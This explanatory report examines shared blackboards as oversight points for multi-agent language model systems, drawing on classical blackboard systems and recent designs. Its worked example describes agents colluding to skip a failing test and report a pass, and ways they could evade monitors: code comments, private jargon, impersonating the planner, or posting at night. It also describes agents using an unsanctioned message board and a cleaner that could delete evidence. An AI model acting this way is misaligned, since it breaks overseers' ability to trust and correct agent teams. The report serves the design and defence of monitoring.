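# Shared scratchpads as oversight points in multi-agent language model systems

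## What a shared workspace is and what oversight needs from it

A shared workspace, or shared scratchpad, is a store of text that several AI agents read and write to coordinate. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as write text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning a step, acting on it and observing the result before planning again. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when one can affect what another does or knows. It can do so through a call from one program to another, a message in plain English or a file that both agents open.

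Agents that work together usually do so by message passing, where one agent writes directly to another, but they can instead all publish to one central store. Computer scientists built the first systems with a central store in the 1970s, including the speech recogniser Hearsay-II, and called the store a blackboard. Blackboards are still less common than message passing. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed several dozen language model systems and found only a handful that use one. In *Terrarium*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025) revived the design for a testbed on which they study attacks against agents, partly because they needed a central channel to inspect what the agents told one another. Blackboards are attractive for oversight generally because a monitor would have one place to look. A monitor is a person, program or model that reads what agents write or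 do and raises alarms.

A shared workspace differs from a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a single model writes for itself before it answers or acts. *BusMA* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by design. Each agent's reasoning stays in its own memory, and only the messages it posts reach the common history. A monitor reading that history therefore sees requests and results but little of the reasoning behind them.

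In return, the monitor gets text that the agents have a practical need to write. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a study of how to keep chains of thought useful to monitors, notes that recent models can do more and more without written reasoning, which already casts doubt on how long monitors can rely on reading it. A model working alone can leave its reasoning unwritten, but an agent with a finding that another agent needs has to put it into some channel. That channel may not be the board, and the wording may not be plain.

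### Counting channels

The simplest argument for a board is that it leaves a monitor fewer channels to watch. If every agent in a team of n can message the n − 1 others, and each link joins two agents, there are n(n − 1)/2 links. Ten agents have 45 links and a hundred have 4,950, so the work of watching each link separately grows roughly with the square of the team's size. If the same hundred agents coordinate only through a board, the monitor has one store to read.

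Direct messaging also makes it harder to work out what went wrong. When a task fails in a network of agents that delegate to one another, the fault may have passed through several agents before anyone notices it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving every task an identifier that is passed along with each delegation, and describes finding the root cause as intractable without one.

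The arithmetic is limited evidence because it counts the places to look, not the amount of text to read. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured the overhead of coordination against a single agent doing the same work. The overhead was 263 per cent for teams in which every agent could message every other, and 285 per cent for teams that routed everything through one coordinating agent. The second design has far fewer links but no less overhead, so whoever reads the hub should not expect less to read.

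The other reason is that a single record does not strictly require a board. In BusMA, agents address their messages to particular other agents, much as in direct messaging, but the system that carries the messages also appends each one to a common history. A monitor reading that history has the same advantage as one reading a board, because in both cases everything passes through one point that keeps a copy.

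### Four conditions

Whether that one point is any use to a monitor depends on coverage, legibility, attribution and response.

Coverage is the share of the agents' coordination that passes through the workspace. Some designs aim for full coverage. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), for example, describes a system whose agents communicate only through the blackboard. But a design that aims for full coverage may not achieve it. *AgentSpy* (2026) recounts a case in which agents had to build a spreadsheet together using only local files. A technical fault prevented them from opening files that other agents had saved, so they exchanged the spreadsheet through a file-hosting site on the open internet. They need not have been hiding anything, since they had a task to finish and the approved route was broken.

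Coverage is also hard to measure, because it is a fraction and the board shows only the numerator. To estimate the denominator, a monitor needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the three things *AgentSpy* records: the commands each agent ran, the files it touched and the outside machines it contacted.

Legibility is the degree to which an outside reader can understand from an entry what the agents understand from it. Reid and colleagues describe how agents in a common environment keep adapting to one another until their vocabulary and conventions no longer match the original task, even though each agent reasons correctly from the information it has. An outsider may therefore recognise every word of an entry in ordinary English and still get its meaning wrong.

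Attribution means being able to show who wrote an entry and that nobody has altered it since. Computer security has long required this. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, a manual for systems that handle classified information, calls for enough detail to trace an event to a specific individual or process. The sample blackboard in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives each entry a plain-text author field, which is only as reliable as the mechanism that fills it in. In BusMA, the system that carries messages adds the sender and a sequence number to each one. This is better evidence because the agent that writes the message does not supply them.

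Response means that someone reads the entries in time and has the power to act on them. NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards agency, warned that even the best record has limited value without timely review, and that people can almost never review records by hand in real time on a large system with many users. This is harder still with agents, which write faster than the users of 1997 did. Reid and colleagues expect human reviewers to tire and start trusting the machine's output, and they want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools or roll back what it has done.

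*Monitorability Is Trainable* lists three ways in which reading a single model's chain of thought can fail: the text omits the information, the text contains it in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from clear text. These correspond fairly closely to coverage, legibility and response. Oversight of a board also needs attribution, which has no counterpart on the list, presumably because a chain of thought has only one author.

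### A three-agent coding team

Anthropic has built a coding team of three agents that communicate by writing and reading files. A planner turns a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application and grades it. A similar hypothetical team, with a planner, a coder and a tester, is enough to illustrate the four conditions.

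Suppose the team has to add a password reset to an online shop. The planner posts a specification to the board, including a rule that reset links expire after fifteen minutes. The coder posts that the feature is ready. The tester posts that test 4 fails because an old link still opens the account. After two failed fixes, the coder posts a request to skip test 4. The tester skips it and reports that all tests pass. The coder and tester have colluded on a small scale, in the sense that they coordinated toward an aim (a clean report) that conflicts with the task the system was given.

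When all four conditions hold, the monitor finds the request, can show that it came from the coder, and alerts a developer, who holds back the release. The table shows what happens when the conditions are removed one at a time.

| Condition that fails | What happens in the team | What the monitor has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The coder leaves the request in a comment in the source code, which the tester also reads. | A failed test, two repairs and a pass. No entry mentions skipping anything. |
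| Legibility | The two agents have come to use "park" for "skip and count as passed". The coder posts "park 4". | The request itself, which looks like a note about scheduling. |
| Attribution | The coder posts a new specification under the planner's name, without the expiry rule. | A change of plan, apparently from the agent whose job it is to make one. |
| Response | The coder posts the request in plain words at two in the morning. The release goes out at three. | The whole story, when the developer arrives at nine. |

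Slow response is easier to notice than a failure of coverage because an operator can measure it. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long alerts wait in the queue, or planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. A failure of coverage leaves nothing on the board to measure. In the first row of the table, for example, the board looks exactly as it would if the coder had repaired the fault.

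Some failures would not appear even on a perfect board. In early runs of its real team, Anthropic found that the evaluator would identify genuine bugs, conclude that they did not matter much, and approve the work. The developer discovered this by reading the evaluator's logs. No second agent was involved, so there was no coordination for a board to capture, and an "approved" entry would have looked normal. Reading a workspace can therefore supplement the monitoring of individual agents but cannot replace it.

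### Stopping, deterring and reconstructing

People who propose a readable board may want it to stop harm as it happens, deter it, or help reconstruct it afterwards. These aims put different demands on the design.

Stopping harm depends most on response, and there may be only seconds to respond, so software has to do most of the reading. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a monitor in which a small model gives every message and tool call a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system blocks anything that reaches a threshold, 0.5 by default. The model scores each item separately, with no history, so a plan spread over several innocent-looking entries could get past it.

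The timing of the check also matters. If agents post to a board and act without waiting, they may act before the monitor can respond. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by requiring an agent to record each intended action in a log before taking it. Separate programs called voters read the entry and vote on it, another program commits or aborts the action, and only committed actions run. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, this arrangement stopped every unwanted action by the tested model and reduced its performance on legitimate work by 3 per cent. Attacks that required no action still succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time. Each log belongs to a single agent, though agents can post mail to each other's logs, so the result is stronger evidence for checking before acting than for shared boards.

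Deterrence is the weakest of the three aims when applied to agents. NIST explains that people are less likely to get around the rules when they know that a log records their actions and that they are personally accountable for them. But Reid and colleagues point out that agents have transient identities and cannot be dismissed or held liable. A model might still behave differently when its instructions mention a monitor, but this depends on how it was trained and would have to be tested for each model. Deterrence probably works more dependably on the humans responsible, because a company or developer has a reason to be careful if the record can show that it deployed the agent.

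Reconstruction depends much less on a quick response, since investigators can start days later. They can even work out an unfamiliar shorthand if they have enough examples. But they need a complete and unaltered record, which NIST recommended protecting with digital signatures or write-once devices. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes a ledger that only a supervising agent can write to. The agent adds exactly one entry for each decision to accept or refuse another agent's proposal, and entries are never removed.

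Many working boards do not meet that standard, because their builders cared more about showing the current state than keeping a history. When two entries conflict, the sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* keeps the one with the higher confidence score. This suits a team that needs a single answer, but an investigator would also want to see the rejected entry, which is lost unless something else keeps a copy.

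### Keeping agents apart

An alternative to a readable shared workspace is to prevent the agents from communicating with each other. Overseers then have no messages between agents to watch and must monitor each agent separately. Such a team can still be useful, since its agents can work in parallel while a program collects their answers.

Kim and colleagues compared teams of isolated agents, which could not communicate, with single agents given the same computing budget. The loss from not communicating varied widely by task. On web browsing, the isolated agents did 35 per cent worse than a single agent, while agents that could all talk to each other did 9 per cent better. On financial analysis, the isolated agents did 57 per cent better than the single agent, and the best communicating team did about 81 per cent better. On a planning task in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the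 single agent, the isolated team by 70 per cent and the best communicating team by 39 per cent. On command-line tasks, the isolated agents came out 2 per cent ahead, but with only 20 tasks per configuration that is close to no difference.

These figures probably overstate how much performance is lost by isolating agents. The program that collected the isolated agents' answers joined them together without comparing them, and a better collector might recover part of the loss. The models also date from 2025. Still, isolation looks like a good choice for tasks that one agent does best, or where separate agents capture most of the gain, because a board would add something to monitor for little benefit. Web browsing is a better candidate for a board, since teams that communicated did much better at it than teams that didn't.

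Isolation also works only if agents can't get around it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to run separately found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) established this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* from the text the agents left behind. A shared workspace that is meant to capture all communication between agents needs the same safeguards as isolation, because its designers have to close every channel except the workspace itself.

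## How the classical blackboard systems worked and what their builders learned

The builders of the first blackboard systems largely had this closed arrangement from the start, because they wrote every component and decided how it would communicate. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, names the speech recogniser Hearsay-II as the first such system. A team at Carnegie Mellon University developed it between 1971 and 1976 with funding from the US military research agency DARPA, which wanted a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Its predecessor, Hearsay-I, had fewer than 100, as Erman and Lesser report in *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*.

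The team chose a shared store because it expected to keep adding and replacing programs. If the programs had called one another directly, each change would have meant altering several of them. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs science operations for the Hubble Space Telescope, considered a blackboard for a similar reason (STScI, 2012). In its data pipeline, one controller had to know where to send every message, and if a recipient failed, nobody could be sure what state the system was in.

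### One cycle of Hearsay-II

*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a board divided into levels, with measurements of the sound at the bottom, followed by segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each entry is a hypothesis, such as a guess that the word "by" occurred between two points in the recording. It has a label from the set used at its level, a start and end time, and a credibility rating, which runs from 0 to 100 in the paper's worked example. Links connect a hypothesis to the ones that suggested it.

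The programs that read and write these entries are called knowledge sources, or specialists. Each has a condition that defines when it can contribute and an action that adds or changes hypotheses. The word specialist, for example, can contribute when a new syllable appears, and it posts words containing that syllable.

A cycle begins when a specialist changes the board. A tracking program detects the change and queues the condition of every specialist registered for that kind of change. When a condition runs, it examines the board more closely and, if it is met, adds the specialist's action to the queue. The scheduler assigns each queued item a priority and runs the one with the highest. If that item changes the board, the cycle starts again.

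Each queued action comes with a list of the hypotheses that triggered it and an outline of the changes it will probably make. The scheduler therefore has a description of each action before a specialist takes it, much as LogAct requires language model agents to state their actions in advance. Hearsay-II used these descriptions to pick the most useful action, but a monitor could use them to look for unwelcome ones.

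### From sounds to a question

The team's worked example is the spoken question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which a user might ask about a collection of computer science abstracts. The recording lasts 2.25 seconds. One specialist cuts it into segments and estimates how well each matches 98 labels for speech sounds. Another groups the segments into likely syllables, and the word specialist looks up words that contain those syllables and posts 90 of them. Only "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman" are correct, and "any" and "Feigenbaum" are missing.

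The system then joins words that are adjacent in time if the grammar allows them side by side. This produces four fragments: "are" at the start of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). To extend a fragment, one specialist predicts every word that could come before or after it, and another checks the predictions against the sound. The table shows the fragments that led to the right answer.

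| Steps | Fragment | Check on neighbouring words | New fragment (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | "are" | 292 predicted, 277 rejected | "are any" (86) |
| 14–16 | "and Feldman" | 100 predicted, 76 rejected | "Feigenbaum and Feldman" (85) |
| 17–18 | "Feigenbaum and Feldman" | 8 predicted, 1 rejected | "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" (84) |
| 23–25 | "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" | 10 predicted, 5 rejected; "any" was already on the board | The whole question (85) |

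A reader can trace "Feigenbaum" to the grammar's prediction from "and Feldman" and the sounds that matched it. The system's mistakes are also visible. After "are", it rated the wrong word, "Reddy", at 85 and the correct word, "any", at only 65. It scored "about Feigenbaum and Feldman" at 83, one point below the correct version. After assembling the whole question, the system kept testing openings such as "are Reddy cited by" until step 38, when it stopped and accepted the question it had assembled.

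In a small test, the team ran Hearsay-II on 23 new sentences from one speaker, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. It got at least one word wrong in 19 per cent of sentences, but only 9 per cent led to the wrong database query. On the same tasks, Harpy, another Carnegie Mellon system, made errors of meaning in 5 per cent of sentences and needed about a third as much computing as Hearsay-II.

Harpy had no blackboard. Its builders combined the grammar, vocabulary and pronunciations in advance into a network of 15,000 nodes, which the program searched for the path that best matched the sound. Erman and colleagues attributed Harpy's advantage partly to longer debugging and tuning, but they also accepted that once people know a good method for a problem, they can compile it and may no longer need a system like Hearsay-II. Corkill's *Blackboard Systems*, a 1991 introduction for software developers,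 reports that some teams learned enough from building an application on a blackboard to find that they could do without one. A board used for oversight may face the same pressure, because the people running it could find a faster design just as the system becomes good enough to matter.

### A sonar system and its analysts

HASP and its successor, SIAP, adapted the Hearsay-II design to identify ships and submarines from underwater microphones. *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1982) describes a board that starts with lines on a chart of sound frequencies and builds up to sources of noise, such as a propeller or a shaft, and then to whole vessels. The board can hold several possible answers at once. In one example, a vessel has a weight of 8.4 for the class code-named Cherry, 6.9 for Iris, 6.2 for Tulip and 4.8 for Poppy.

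Every link between entries on the board pointed back to the specialist responsible for it, and a separate list of events paired each change with the rule that had produced it, so an investigator could attribute each change. The list also made up for gaps on the board itself. The board added a new time marker to a value only when the value changed, so changes in its weight could go undated.

Even so, the sonar analysts found explanations drawn from this record hard to follow. The program moved between vessels as evidence came in, while the analysts wanted the full case for one vessel at a time, and only the important steps in it. Printing the chain of inferences in reverse, as most expert systems of the period did, was therefore no use to them. The builders had to add another specialist that searched the history, picked out the important events and put them in an order the analysts would accept.

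This made the record readable, but the analysts now depended on a program to select what was important. Anyone who reads summaries of a busy board used by language model agents would depend on one in the same way. The full history therefore has to stay available, and someone has to check it from time to time.

Between 1976 and 1978 the research organisation MITRE compared the system with two expert analysts. In one test it interpreted the scene as well as one analyst and better than the other. In another its descriptions were very similar to the analysts', except that it reported significantly more vessels. The cause was a signal-processing program, required by the project's sponsor, that broke single wide lines into several narrow ones before the data reached the board. The specialists could reason properly from those lines and still report ships that weren't there. A trace of support goes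 back only as far as the first entry, so an overseer also needs to know how that entry was produced.

### Recording why the system chose an action

Support links show why a system reached a conclusion, but not why it worked on one possibility before others. Hearsay-II recorded a little of this strategy. One of its specialists, which did no recognition itself, posted goals that set how many words the word specialist should propose, and revised them if the search stalled. The rest of the strategy was in the scheduler's priority calculation and its settings.

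Corkill notes that some later systems ran their control component as a blackboard too. The best known is BB1, which Barbara Hayes-Roth developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Its control specialists posted a strategy, checked whether the work was going as expected and changed the strategy if it was not. The scheduler rated waiting actions against the current strategy, so BB1 could explain an action by showing the part of the strategy that had favoured it. In ACCORD, a language built on BB1 for arranging objects under constraints, actions were written as short English-like sentences.

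BB1's explanations were reliable because the entries that explained a choice also produced it. A language model agent can post an equally readable plan on a board and then do something else. The plan becomes a more reliable explanation if other software acts on it directly, for instance by allowing only the tool calls it lists.

### The costs of running a board

Blackboard systems need a scheduler because a change to the board can make far more actions possible than the system has the resources to run. In one experiment, Erman and colleagues compared their system with a version that had no scheduler and ran every action whose condition was met. That version had an error rate of 48 per cent, against 29 per cent with the scheduler, and took more than twice as long.

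But a scheduler can choose well only if its ratings are accurate. On average, the correct word ranked between fourth and fifth among about 20 wrong ones for the same stretch of sound. The ratings of sounds and syllables were so poor that choosing the most promising action at those levels did harm. The team went back to processing sounds and syllables in a fixed order, and let the scheduler choose freely only once there were word sequences to compare.

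Another problem is the amount of material on the board. Corkill points out that a specialist should not have to read everything to find the few entries it can use, and that many entries may never be useful to any specialist. Deleting them early is risky, because an entry that looks irrelevant can become important once other parts of the problem are further along. Builders usually divided the board into regions and notified each specialist only of the kinds of change it had registered for.

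Some material in Hearsay-II also never reached the board. The word specialist posted only its better candidates and kept the rest in its own memory. This was sensible, but a reader of the board could not see every word the specialist had considered. If a designer limits what language model agents may post so that they have less to read, the monitor will also miss part of the record.

Contention for entries was not a problem while specialists ran one at a time, and the board changed in a single order that anyone could reconstruct. With several processors, two specialists may try to change the same entry at once, or one may be working from an entry that another is about to replace. Rice, Nii and Aiello (1989), in *Experiments on Cage and Poligon*, measured the performance of two blackboard systems designed for multiprocessor machines. Decker, Garvey and colleagues (1991), in *Effects of Parallelism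 on Blackboard System Scheduling*, ran specialists in parallel on a shared board and gave the scheduler new information about how the system's goals were related, so that it could choose tasks to run together.

Running specialists in parallel had limited benefits. *Speed, compilers and multi-core processors* (2009), a post on a programmers' mailing list, recalls that on parallel blackboard systems it was always better to use the extra processors to make each specialist faster than to run several at once. A quick result could rule out a bad line of search before other specialists spent time on it.

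Language model agents often run at the same time, so their monitors cannot rely on the simple order that Hearsay-II had. Numbering the entries shows the order in which they arrived. To find out why an agent acted, an investigator also needs to know which entries it had read by then, which a board that logs only writes does not record.

Blackboard systems took considerable resources to build as well as to run. Nii (1986), in *Blackboard Application Systems, Blackboard Systems and a Knowledge Engineering Perspective*, distinguishes application systems, which combine the blackboard machinery with knowledge of one problem, from skeletal systems, which leave that knowledge out so that others can add their own. Several universities produced skeletal systems, but Corkill still found few blackboard applications in use by 1991, partly, he thought, because for years every team had to write the machinery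 from scratch. One application in daily use advised the operators of a phosphorus furnace, and he lists better records of all recommendations and actions for later analysis among its benefits.

### Limits of the comparison with agents

These systems are good evidence that people can inspect a board and work out how the system reached a conclusion, but much weaker evidence that a board helps against agents with a reason to avoid it. The specialists were fixed programs with no aims of their own, and none of the tests described here included one that was trying to mislead the others.

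Blackboards were also easier to keep legible. A Hearsay-II specialist could not start using "by" to mean something else, because programmers had defined the labels and the code that read them. Corkill warns against "private jargon" that only a few specialists understand, but his concern is that other specialists will be unable to use the information. He means a format that a developer chose, which someone could look up, whereas language model agents that settle on a shorthand while working together leave no documentation of it.

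Blackboards captured less of the communication between specialists than the usual description suggests. Specialists normally communicated only through the board, but Hearsay-II had at least one exception. The program that checked predicted words could search the word specialist's private memory for candidates that had never been posted. If it found a match, the word appeared on the board, but the exchange that produced it had taken place off the board. The builders wrote this shortcut themselves because it was useful, so an overseer should check the code before assuming that a board records all communication.

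An overseer might respond by requiring every specialist to do all its work on the board. Erman and colleagues tried something close to this, but most of their specialists used private data structures suited to their own tasks, and attempts to move that work onto the board either failed completely or slowed the system intolerably. They settled for a compromise in which specialists posted results that others might need and kept most of their intermediate work private. A monitor of language model agents would probably have to accept a similar compromise.

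The scheduler also relied on specialists to estimate their own work accurately. In the design Corkill describes, each specialist estimates the quality of its contribution and the resources it will need before doing the work, and the control component uses these estimates to choose which specialist runs next. This is reasonable when a programmer has written the estimate and can correct it. But an agent could get more turns, and so more influence over the result, by making its estimates too favorable, without posting anything false about the task. A scheduler for such agents would have to compare each estimate with what the agent then delivered, and give less weight to estimates from agents that regularly overpromised.

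## How current language model systems build a shared workspace

Recent systems have kept the blackboard but changed the scheduler. Hearsay-II needed a program to rate every waiting action, whereas a language model can read the board and judge whether it has something to add. Designers disagree about how much to rely on that judgement.

### A control unit that picks the speakers

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, by Bochen Han and Songmao Zhang, stays closest to the classical design. For each question, a language model first writes descriptions of a few suitable experts. These experts join five standing agents: a planner, a critic, a decider, a cleaner that removes unhelpful messages, and a conflict-resolver. The control unit, which is also a language model, reads the question, the board and a description of each agent, then picks the agents for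 the next round. Each chosen agent receives the whole board as its prompt and adds its output. The cycle ends when the decider finds enough on the board to give an answer. If the decider hasn't given one after four rounds, every agent proposes an answer and the system takes the one most similar to the others.

The agents have no memory of their own, so anything an agent needs from an earlier round has to be on the board. A monitor that reads the board therefore has unusually good coverage, because it can read nearly everything the agents work from.

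The exception is a set of private spaces where agents can argue when the conflict-resolver finds that their messages contradict each other. They can then post revised messages publicly. A monitor that reads only the public space would see the revisions but not the argument that led to them. The private spaces are part of the same store, so an operator could give the monitor access to them.

The gain in accuracy was small. The system averaged 81.7 per cent on six benchmarks, while Qwen, one of its two underlying models, scored 80.1 per cent reasoning step by step on its own. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, Qwen alone scored higher than the mixed team, 76.4 per cent to 72.8 per cent. A team of only Qwen agents scored 78.6 per cent.

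### Requests that agents volunteer to answer

In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) let the agents decide when to contribute. Their system, developed at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, answers questions that depend on finding the right files in a large collection. A language model clusters the files by name, and a separate helper agent studies each cluster's files in advance. Another helper searches the web.

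A main agent works on the question and posts a request when it needs something, such as data with particular columns. Each helper reads the request and decides whether to reply. In one example, three of the eight helpers replied and together found every file needed to answer the question.

The replies go to a separate board that only the main agent reads, because the designers did not want helpers to influence one another. This also helps with oversight. Like isolated agents, the helpers have no approved way to coordinate among themselves, but a monitor can still read both boards.

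The board doesn't include the main agent's planning or the code it runs. It also doesn't record refusals, since a helper that declines a request posts nothing. A monitor can't tell from the board whether a silent helper had no relevant files, overlooked them or withheld them. Designers could require a short reply explaining each refusal, though this would add more text.

### A shared log with no main agent

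*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeLM, a system that runs several coding agents on the same task without any controller. The agents coordinate through a task queue and a shared log. Each agent has its own copy of the files and submits its own complete solution.

An agent claims an item from the queue, which stops the others from claiming it. When it learns something that could help them, it posts a short entry: a FACT for a finding, a FAIL for an approach that did not work, or a summary of a finished item. Nobody can edit a posted entry. An agent that finds a fault in another agent's result posts a FAIL describing when the fault occurs, and the correction follows as a new entry.

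Agents can attach files to an entry, and the system stores a copy of each file as it was at that moment. A monitor can therefore inspect the code that passed between agents as well as their descriptions of it. The agents exchanged a lot of code, importing shared files 5,237 times over 720 agent runs.

The log can also show why an agent changed course. In a task to design an optical device, agent 1 posted that agent 3 had just claimed the five settings agent 1 was tuning. Agent 1 then stopped its search and went back to another part of the design.

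However, coverage depends on what the agents choose to publish. Their instructions tell them to keep entries brief and leave out routine updates. The system itself records only whether each agent is starting, is running or has ended.

The agents did have a practical reason to use the log. When Mao and colleagues replaced it with direct messages between two agents, most of the speed gain disappeared. The team's speed relative to a single agent fell from 1.54 times to 1.09 times with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and from 2.02 times to 1.03 times with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ten tasks are a small sample, but the result is encouraging for oversight because agents are less likely to abandon a log that helps them finish sooner.

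### What the board costs

The table compares each system with an alternative that its developers tested. It shows token use or monetary cost. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model processes.

| System | Alternative | Score (board v. alternative) | Cost (board v. alternative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Zhang, 500 MATH problems | ChatEval, in which agents debate | 72.6% v. 70.2% | 4.7 million v. 5.5 million tokens |
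| Han and Zhang, 500 MATH problems | MultiPersona, a cheaper form of debate | 72.6% v. 65.8% | 4.7 million v. 2.2 million tokens |
| Salemi and colleagues, three benchmarks | A main agent that assigns tasks to named helpers | 28.5% v. 24.0% | 1.8 times as much per question |
| DeLM, two GPT-6 Astra agents | One agent | 85.0% v. 71.7% | $13.65 v. $9.01 per task |
| DeLM, two Claude Opus 5.5 agents | One agent | 93.3% v. 81.7% | $17.91 v. $20.31 per task |

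A shared board can use few tokens, but the total depends heavily on how agents read it. In Han and Zhang's system, every agent reads the whole board each time it acts, and more than three quarters of the tokens were input. If each new entry requires its author to read all the earlier ones, a board with m entries requires m(m − 1)/2 readings, or 780 for 40 entries. If four agents instead read each of the 40 entries once, the total is 160.

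This is why the control unit saves so many tokens. When Han and Zhang removed it and let the agents decide whether to respond, token use rose to between 2.9 and 4.5 times as much, with almost no change in accuracy. Hearsay-II also needed a scheduler to limit computation, but its scheduler improved accuracy as well.

DeLM keeps costs down by showing each agent only what is new on the board since it last looked. Reading the board accounted for 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of the cost of a task with Claude Opus 5.5, and 7.7 to 17.7 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. DeLM was also cheaper than having one agent delegate to subagents, which is a more common way of running a team. On the same tasks, delegation with GPT-6 Astra cost $25.80 per task and was no more accurate than a single GPT-6 Astra agent working alone.

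The finished logs averaged less than 15,000 tokens, or perhaps 11,000 words, so a person could read one in under an hour, though the attached files would take longer.

### Keeping a complete record

A short board takes less compute to read, so designers have a reason to delete messages. In Han and Zhang's system, the cleaner removes messages it classes as useless or redundant. When they had the cleaner mark those messages but leave them in place, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks: from 85.2 to 84.4 per cent on general knowledge, from 54.0 to 53.5 on graduate-level science, and from 72.6 to 71.0 on mathematics. The drop was about 18 questions out of more than 1,800, so it could be chance, but it is plausible that agents do better with less clutter.

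Deletion is a serious loss for an investigator. The cleaner is itself a language model, so it could remove the evidence if it were colluding with other agents.

Designers can avoid this conflict by separating what agents see from what the system stores. Every message goes into an append-only log, which accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. The cleaner edits only the agents' view of the log, and each removal is recorded as a new entry. Corrections are also added as new entries, so the log keeps every version.

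An instruction not to edit old entries works only if agents follow it, so the storage has to enforce the rule. A program that the agents cannot modify should hold the log and add the author's name to each entry. It can also store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. If someone later alters an old entry, the hash will no longer match unless they also replaced it.

Coding agents can use a code repository as a shared workspace. *An Accidental Blackboard*, a practitioner's account on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, describes agents that worked from plans stored in the same repository as the code. The agents updated the plans as they worked, so each could see how far the others had got. A repository normally keeps old versions and attaches a name to each change. But that name is unverified text unless the author signs the change cryptographically, and users with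 enough access can rewrite the history. To rely on the repository as evidence, an operator would need to require signatures and block changes to the history.

### Checking entries before they are accepted

A complete log can still be full of entries that should never have reached the other agents. *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by letting agents propose changes to the board but not write to it. The board is a tree of named fields, and each proposal, or patch, specifies the field to change and its new value.

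Before work starts, an agent called the Architect writes a blueprint for the task. It defines the fields, the parts of the board each agent may read or change, and the events that call each agent into action. After that an ordinary program, the kernel, runs the board. It gives an agent the part of the board it may see, receives a patch in return, and accepts the patch only if all of these hold:

- The patch has the correct format and uses permitted operations. Deletion is off by default.
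- The agent has permission to change those fields.
- The changes work when the kernel applies them to a temporary copy of the board.
- The resulting board has the right fields and types of value.
- The change breaks none of the task's other rules.

In one published run in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents navigate through text, the goal was to put a clean apple on the dining table. The planner submitted a patch that filled in the current subgoal, the object, its destination and the work's status. The planner had permission to change those fields and the result fitted the blueprint, so the kernel accepted the patch and the other agents could act on it.

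In another of the paper's examples, an evidence collector may add evidence but may not change the status of a claim. If it submits a correctly formatted patch that sets a claim's status to "verified", the patch fails the permission check because only the verifier may change that field. The board does not change, and the log records the attempt and the reason for refusing it. A monitor can treat such attempts as a warning sign. The same check would stop the coder in the password example from posting a new specification under the planner's name, because the kernel tracks which agent it called.

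The kernel also records a hash of what each agent saw before it proposed a change, which a log of writes alone would not show. An investigator can replay the log to rebuild the board at any point, then use the hash to check which part the agent received. Agents can also guard against outdated information by making a patch apply only if a field still has the value they saw.

Zhang and colleagues inserted 200 faults of each type into PatchBoard and two simpler blackboards. The table shows how often each fault got through.

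| Fault | Plain blackboard | Blackboard with structured entries | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed entry | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type of value | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Change without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim in the correct form | 70% | 66% | 43% |

Structured entries alone did little to stop unauthorised changes, so the permission check is worth having even on a board with a strict format. But checking an entry's form cannot establish that it is true, and 43 per cent of false claims still got through. A coded message in a permitted text field presumably would too.

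PatchBoard completed 84.6 per cent of 630 ALFWorld runs, compared with 61.6 per cent for Flock, another blackboard system, and 30.8 per cent for a team built with LangGraph, a popular framework for agent workflows. It used 45,500 tokens per success, compared with 64,200 for Flock and 368,300 for the LangGraph team. In the apple run, the field definitions, restricted views and formatting instructions took up only 1.5 per cent of the tokens. ALFWorld suits this design because its tasks have a clear state and finish. On a question-answering test, PatchBoard was about as accurate as the other two systems, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims.

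The weak point for oversight is the Architect, a language model that decides what every other agent may do. The kernel checks that the blueprint is well formed, but not that its permissions are sensible. A person could review the permissions, which would be a good use of limited human attention because each task has only one blueprint and it is ready before the other agents start.

### Passing vectors instead of text

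In all these systems, agents communicate in text. Researchers have also developed ways for models to exchange their internal state, which is faster than exchanging text. As a language model reads, it computes two vectors (lists of numbers) for each token at each of its layers. It stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *Agent Primitives* (2026) relies on the fact that a model's next word depends on the earlier text only through this cache. If one agent gives its cache to another that runs on the same model, the second can continue as though it had processed the text itself.

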